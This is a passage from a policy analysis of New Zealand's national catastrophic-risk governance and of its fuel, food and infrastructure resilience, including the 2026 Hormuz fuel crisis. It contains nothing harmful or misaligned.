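Adapt Research noted that a series of official reports on risk stopped after the chief science adviser, Peter Gluckman, finished his term and the government changed. It also wrote that an unsupportive government had left a public health advisory committee powerless, even though the law required the committee to exist. To make the commissioner's work less fragile, it proposed guaranteeing the commissioner's funding and reporting duties in law.

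The comparison favours the commissioner, however, because Boyd and Wilson judged existing bodies on how they worked at the time but credited the commissioner with features that Parliament "could" design into the job. They also marked down a standing commission, such as the Climate Change Commission, because priorities probably have to be set at the centre of government, although a commissioner would be outside the centre too. They did accept that other structures could work if designed to meet the seven tests.

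The case for relying on DPMC is that it can act on what it finds. It advises the Prime Minister, brings chief executives together and decides which agency is responsible for each risk, while a commissioner could only give advice. A second assessment team might also compete with DPMC for the same few experts.

DPMC could instead carry out the assessment and a commissioner could check it. Boyd and Wilson moved towards this division of work in later work, when they called the commissioner a "third line of defence". In company risk management, the first line is the people who run an activity, the second is the specialists who oversee its risks, and the third is an independent auditor.

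Gluckman has also called for reform. In 2021, he and Anne Bardsley, his deputy at a University of Auckland research centre, wanted the Auditor-General to oversee risk assessment. After the destructive storms of early 2023, they suggested a new national risk assessment authority, according to Koi Tū's *National risk assessment authority needed to better prepare for risk*.

### The government's reorganisation

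In 2025 Cabinet abolished the National Hazards Board, the group of officials the hazards briefing was written for, and created a National Resilience Board to cover both hazards and threats. In March 2026 the Ministry for the Environment set up a separate forum on natural hazards. Cabinet also reduced four overlapping agency roles to two. One agency coordinates long-term work on a risk, and another leads the response in a crisis.

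These changes answer part of Boyd and Wilson's criticism. One board can now weigh a pandemic against a cyberattack, and the Prime Minister is due to report each year on how well the government is managing national risks.

The reorganisation does not provide an independent overseer. DPMC's chief executive chairs the National Resilience Board. The department also chairs the National Security Board, assigns the agencies' roles and assures ministers that the system is working, so it is responsible for judging a system that it runs. The reorganisation has also not produced the kind of public assessment Boyd and Wilson want.

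### Support from parties and the public

In a 2023 survey, PHCC asked the five parliamentary parties about a possible law on global risks. Only one party clearly favoured considering a law like the American one, according to Scoop. Every party except National mentioned climate change, but only one mentioned pandemics and only one mentioned cyberattacks. The release did not report whether PHCC had asked about a commissioner.

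The public was more supportive. Kerr and colleagues surveyed 1,012 adults in 2024 and weighted the results to match the population by age, gender, education and ethnicity. They found that 66% wanted the government to make specific plans for catastrophes such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, and 60% wanted a dedicated commission or agency to monitor and report on such risks. Between 8% and 15% opposed the proposals, and about a quarter were neutral or unsure.

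Support differed little by political orientation. Its strongest predictor was trust in scientists, so a campaign led by scientists may struggle to persuade the people who remain doubtful. The 60% figure does not measure support for a parliamentary commissioner in particular, since "commission or agency" could also describe an ordinary government office.

In April 2026, Boyd and Wilson were still asking for a commissioner or a Chief Risk Officer. DPMC included neither post in the governance arrangements it published that July, and it is unclear whether any party or minister has endorsed the idea.

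## Fuel, food and infrastructure for a long loss of trade

Boyd and Wilson also want New Zealand to be able to feed itself and keep basic services running if ships stop arriving. A nuclear war, a severe solar storm or an eruption beside Asian shipping lanes could each stop imports of fuel, medicines and spare parts. Adapt Research calls the collapse of trade the one consequence that "nearly all global catastrophes share".

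If that is right, one set of preparations would help with many risks. Suppose five kinds of catastrophe each had a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of cutting off trade. An official who looked at them separately might conclude each time that a fuel refinery was not worth building, even though the five together would cut off trade about once every 200 years. Boyd and Wilson (2026) argue in *From Technocracy to Democracy* for adding up the likelihoods before comparing costs and benefits.

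One preparation can cover only some disasters. Electric trucks could keep food moving if a war stopped oil shipments, but they would be much less useful if a solar storm brought down the power grid. A nuclear or volcanic winter would shrink harvests, so farmers would need more land as well as fuel.

The argument predates the NZCat project. In a May 2022 submission on freight, Adapt Research (2022) asked the government to plan for partial or total isolation, including a complete lack of oil, and to have experts look for ways each plan could fail. At the time it favoured electric vehicles and locally made hydrogen. Boyd and his colleagues later turned to biodiesel, because farm machinery is slow and expensive to electrify and can run on biodiesel now.

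### Survival infrastructure

In their 2023 submission on critical infrastructure, Boyd and colleagues defined survival infrastructure as that which supplies water, food, shelter, heating, sewerage, energy and communications during a disaster. They called infrastructure that protects economic and social functions beyond that level "merely critical". They suggested that planners start with what each person needs to survive and work up to the minimum that each industry must supply.

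They also thought DPMC was concentrating too much on the infrastructure New Zealand already had. Regulators can make a power company strengthen its lines, but regulating existing infrastructure doesn't provide what the country lacks. The submission's examples of what might be missing were a biodiesel refinery to keep farms running, a stock of frost-resistant seed, more coastal ships, and data services within New Zealand that could process payments if overseas cloud providers failed.

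The seed stock might be among the cheaper items. In *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (2023), Wilson, Payne and Boyd suggested that officials look into storing enough extra seed for one growing season. Farmers could then save seed from the first harvest instead of depending on imports.

Some of these assets would lose money in normal times, so Boyd and colleagues wanted the state to pay for those the market would not fund. They proposed borrowing to build them immediately and spreading the repayments among everyone who benefits, including future taxpayers. They opposed sacrificing basic needs to meet "arbitrary public debt ratios".

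Borrowing makes most sense if the asset stays useful for as long as the loan lasts. Coastal ships might, but a biodiesel refinery is less likely to, since Wilson himself expects farm machinery to become electric in the long term (University of Otago, *Greater fuel resilience needed*). A government that has already borrowed heavily also has less room to borrow after an earthquake.

Boyd and colleagues wanted providers to be able to maintain a minimum service without imported fuel, parts, expertise or data services. This is a very demanding standard for a small country. A water company, for example, can store spare pumps but can't easily make new ones. Boyd and colleagues preferred to help providers meet the standard with public money rather than threaten them with penalties.

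The reforms they commented on made slow progress. MBIE's *Fuel Security Plan* (November 2025) still described reform of the 2002 emergency management law as under way, so the 2023 bill that Boyd and colleagues criticised had not replaced it. The plan contains stock rules for fuel companies but mentions no general resilience standards like those DPMC had consulted on. It is unclear whether DPMC's planned second consultation on infrastructure took place.

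### How much diesel would it take to feed the country?

In the 2023 submission, Boyd and colleagues estimated that canola grown on about 1% of the country's grain land could fuel enough farming to feed the population. In 2024, Boyd, Ragnarsson and colleagues published the full study, *Mitigating imported fuel dependency in agricultural production*, which confirmed the figure for the most favourable case, in which the climate stays normal and everyone lives on wheat.

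New Zealand's 5.1 million people eat about 16.2 trillion kilojoules a year. A kilogram of wheat contains 14,000 kilojoules, so supplying that energy from wheat alone would take about 1.16 million tonnes, which would need 117,000 hectares at a yield of 9.9 tonnes per hectare.

Each hectare of wheat needs about 43 litres of diesel from soil preparation to harvest, or 5.0 million litres a year in all. Trucks making 20-kilometre round trips to processing plants would use another 0.4 million, bringing the total to 5.4 million.

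A hectare of canola yields enough oil to replace roughly 1,230 litres of diesel, so 4,400 hectares would supply the wheat farms and trucks. Growing and moving the canola also takes fuel, which adds about 200 hectares, for a total of 4,600 hectares, or 0.9% of the land under grain.

The table shows how the figures change with the food and the climate. Its nuclear winter rows also assume round trips of 100 kilometres.

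| Food and climate | Land for food (hectares) | Diesel per year (million litres) | Canola as share of current grain land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, normal climate | 117,000 | 5.4 | 0.9% |
| Potatoes, normal climate | 84,000 | 12.3 | 2.2% |
| Dairy, normal climate | 642,000 | 38.7 | 6.8% |
| Wheat, severe nuclear winter | 300,000 | 14.7 | 7.2% |
| Potatoes, severe nuclear winter | 215,000 | 37.5 | 18.4% |
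| Dairy, severe nuclear winter | 1,646,000 | 107.6 | 52.8% |

Nuclear winter is so damaging because it reduces the yields of both food crops and canola. The paper uses a scenario near the high end of published estimates, with 150 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere and a 61% fall in New Zealand's crop yields. It also cites an estimate of about 30 million tonnes for a full war between the United States and Russia, with a wide margin of error.

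Even in the best case, farmers would need 2.7 times as much land in wheat as they have now, and 6.5 times as much in canola. The calculation does not cover delivering flour to households, and people would also want other foods.

New Zealand used 3.7 billion litres of diesel in 2019, or about 10 million a day, so a 21-day reserve is roughly 213 million litres. (The study says at one point that this amount would last 28 days, but its own consumption figure gives 21.) *Every country in our supply chain*, a 2026 commentary, put daily use at 12.3 million litres and onshore stocks at about 220 million, enough for 18 days. Making those stocks last three months would mean cutting consumption by four-fifths.

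However, 5.4 million litres is only about half a day of normal national use. Storing that much would cost the government far less than building a refinery, and Marsden Point, the largest import terminal, already has about 280 million litres of tank space. Such a small reserve might not need new tanks, which would avoid Boyd and colleagues' objection that new tanks would become useless as the country moves away from oil.

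The case for a refinery is stronger if isolation lasts for years, because diesel usually keeps for only 6 to 24 months. Hospitals, water pumps and freight would also compete with farms for whatever was left. The study presents biodiesel as one possible part of a fuel plan, and the university's announcement said officials still needed to compare it with the alternatives.

### Trade shocks and critical minerals

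In the infrastructure submission, Boyd and colleagues said they had also given the Productivity Commission's inquiry into economic resilience 12 recommendations for reducing national risk. The commission's final advice was mostly about a different problem, how to help firms better withstand trade shocks. According to Scoop's *Known Policy Challenges Must Be Tackled Head-on To Strengthen Economic Resilience*, the commission wanted innovation policy to help firms export high-value products and diversify their markets.

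Having customers in ten countries helps an exporter if one of them closes its market, but not if shipping stops everywhere. The commission also called for strong institutions and a longer-term focus on resilience, which overlaps with Boyd and Wilson's wider argument. It is unclear whether the submission influenced this advice. The NZ Herald reported that the commission was about to close.

The later submission on critical minerals is public in full. MBIE had asked for comments on a draft list by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. In *Submission form*, Boyd and Wilson asked MBIE to add gold, silver, iron, limestone, thermal coal, salt, iodine and geological hydrogen. They also supported keeping seven minerals already on the draft, including phosphate and potassium for fertiliser.

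They argued that salt matters because it can preserve food without refrigeration and is a raw material for chlorine, which makes tap water safe. Iodine matters because New Zealand soils contain little of it. Coal could generate electricity if a nuclear winter reduced the rainfall that feeds hydroelectric dams. Gold could pay for Australian medicines if the New Zealand dollar collapsed.

Boyd and Wilson also objected more broadly to Wood Mackenzie's method, which used global reserves and global supply to judge how likely a shortage was. Iron looked safe by that test because the world has plenty of it, but New Zealand might be unable to import any. This criticism is fair if the list is meant for catastrophes, but MBIE had mainly designed it for the current economy and for trade with partner countries. Listing a mineral also does not provide the machinery to extract it, a problem Boyd and Wilson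 partly anticipated when they suggested giving more weight to surface deposits and scrap metal. It is unclear whether their submission affected the final list.

### The Fuel Security Plan

MBIE commissioned a study of fuel supply before it drafted its plan. *Fuel Security Study*, by the consultants Twomey, Heuser and colleagues, came out in February 2025. MBIE said the study's main finding was that supply chains were "largely resilient", and said that the cheapest way to improve fuel security was a faster move to electricity and other alternatives. Boyd and Wilson estimated that in a catastrophic disruption, fuel stocks would last about 160 days if the government rationed them severely for essential services, and complained that the study had obscured this.

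The draft plan attracted 47 submissions. MBIE's Cabinet paper *Releasing the Fuel Security Plan* (2025) reports that four submitters raised global catastrophic risks and 11 wanted the government to work out how much fuel critical services need. Another 25 wanted it to support domestic production and use of alternative fuels. The paper doesn't name the submitters, so it doesn't show whether Adapt Research was among the four.

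The minister, Shane Jones, made only "minor amendments" in response. The published plan still lacks fuel volumes for critical services, which Boyd and Wilson had ranked as New Zealand's second most urgent need in 2023. It also does not discuss nuclear war or a complete halt to imports.

The plan is closer to the submissions on fuel stocks. Importers with more than 10% of the market must hold 28 days of diesel from July 2028, up from 21. But the government announced plans for a 28-day total in 2022, so the 2025 submissions can't have prompted the increase. The legal minimum also counts fuel on ships within New Zealand's exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast.

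On domestic fuels, MBIE promised to set a standard for renewable diesel, simplify approval for production plants and consider special economic zones. It offered no money for a refinery. The Cabinet paper called some alternative technologies "expensive" and others unclear or at an early stage. The government had already abandoned a bill to require biofuel use.

Industry groups wanted different things. Energy Resources Aotearoa, the energy industry's lobby group, supported more resilience but called the existing system "robust" in its *Submission on the draft Fuel Security Plan* (2025). For the road freight industry, Transporting New Zealand backed larger domestic diesel stocks in its *Transporting NZ submission to MBIE on the Draft Fuel Security Plan* (2025). MBIE left some of the planning to companies, which it considered best placed to organise fuel trucks and drivers. Companies know their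 own networks but have little commercial reason to prepare for a year without imports.

Adapt Research also announced a submission on the draft National Infrastructure Plan. According to Scoop's *Plan Sets Path For New Zealand’s Infrastructure Over The Next 30 Years*, the Infrastructure Commission received 122 written submissions and 1,557 responses to a public survey, and said it would publish the submissions with the final plan. As with minerals, it is unclear whether Adapt Research's submission changed the plan.

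### The 2026 fuel crisis

The Fuel Security Plan was about three months old when US and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026 started a conflict that soon closed the Strait of Hormuz. Tanker traffic had almost stopped by 6 March, according to MBIE's *Impact of the Middle East conflict on our fuel security* (2026). About a quarter of the world's seaborne oil normally passes through the strait, and most of the crude goes to Asian refineries, which supply New Zealand.

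Within days, petrol reached NZ$3 a litre and some stations began to run out, according to Boyd and Wilson. Diesel later rose above $3.80, almost double its price before the conflict, interest.co.nz reported. But fuel kept arriving. In mid-April, The Spinoff's *One more chance for New Zealand to kick its oil habit* reported diesel stocks of 44 days. The newsletter commentary's figure was 18 days of onshore stock. The Spinoff's figure is higher probably because it includes fuel still at sea.

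The government prepared a contingency plan with several phases. Later phases could prioritise emergency services, freight and food supply, according to investingLive's *New Zealand prepares fuel contingency plan as Hormuz risks threaten supply*. Officials also allowed fuel that met Australian standards to be imported for up to 12 months, which widened the choice of suppliers.

Two other measures could matter after the crisis. In May, New Zealand and Singapore agreed not to restrict exports to each other during economic upheaval (Dodd, 2026, *How should NZ boost its fuel security?*). The government also moved to buy 90 million litres of diesel for storage at Marsden Point. This is roughly nine days of supply according to interest.co.nz, but closer to seven at a use of 12.3 million litres a day.

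Boyd and Wilson said the crisis had exposed a failure to prepare for a known risk. They complained that the government was only now measuring fuel needs, ranking critical users, informing the public and asking outsiders for solutions. Their claim that the country had lacked "onshore resilience measures" goes too far, because fuel companies had been legally required to hold minimum stocks since January 2025 and the 2024 National Fuel Plan listed critical customers. Their complaint about ranking is stronger, since *Every country in our supply chain* counted 14 unranked priority categories.

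To avoid repeating this, Boyd and Wilson proposed a National Vulnerability Register, in which officials would list the systems New Zealand depends on and what would happen if each one failed, whatever the cause. They also proposed a National Mitigation Register, which would add costs to the public list of protective measures they had already asked for. An entry for diesel, for example, could compare larger stocks, a biodiesel refinery, electric trucks and rationing. They suggested letting businesses, researchers and citizens contribute ideas, and using large language models to sort them.

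This would be more useful for spending decisions than the current risk register, which mentions liquid fuel only in a phrase. A government would still need to estimate likelihoods to decide how much protection is worth buying.

### Does a partial shortage test the case?

The Hormuz crisis was much milder than the isolation Boyd and Wilson want New Zealand to prepare for. In Envisory's *Fuel supply disruption scenario analysis*, consultants who had also worked on the 2025 study estimated that the closure might eventually reduce global supply by about 10%. They expected New Zealand businesses to keep buying diesel because they could afford it, while poorer countries might have to cut back more.

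The consultants' scenarios for New Zealand were also limited to one or two lost shipments. MBIE's *Summary of fuel supply disruption scenario analysis* gives a monthly chance of 9% for losing one diesel cargo (45 to 50 million litres, or four to five days of normal use) and 1% for losing two within 20 days. MBIE later judged cancellations less likely than when it commissioned the work.

Boyd and Wilson wrote that losing 10% of fuel for six months is a "fundamentally different problem" from losing all of it for a year, and recommended asking how the crisis could have been worse. If Hormuz had stayed closed for two years, or the war had destroyed most of the region's oil facilities, money and good relations with Singapore might not have been enough.

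The crisis tested whether officials knew how much diesel essential services needed and who should get it first, and it supports Boyd and Wilson's earlier requests on both points. It provides little evidence for or against a biodiesel refinery or a seed stockpile, because imports continued. The Singapore agreement and the relaxed import standards are useful only while ships can reach New Zealand. If ships could not arrive, the 90 million litres at Marsden Point would still help, but would last only about a week at normal rates of use.
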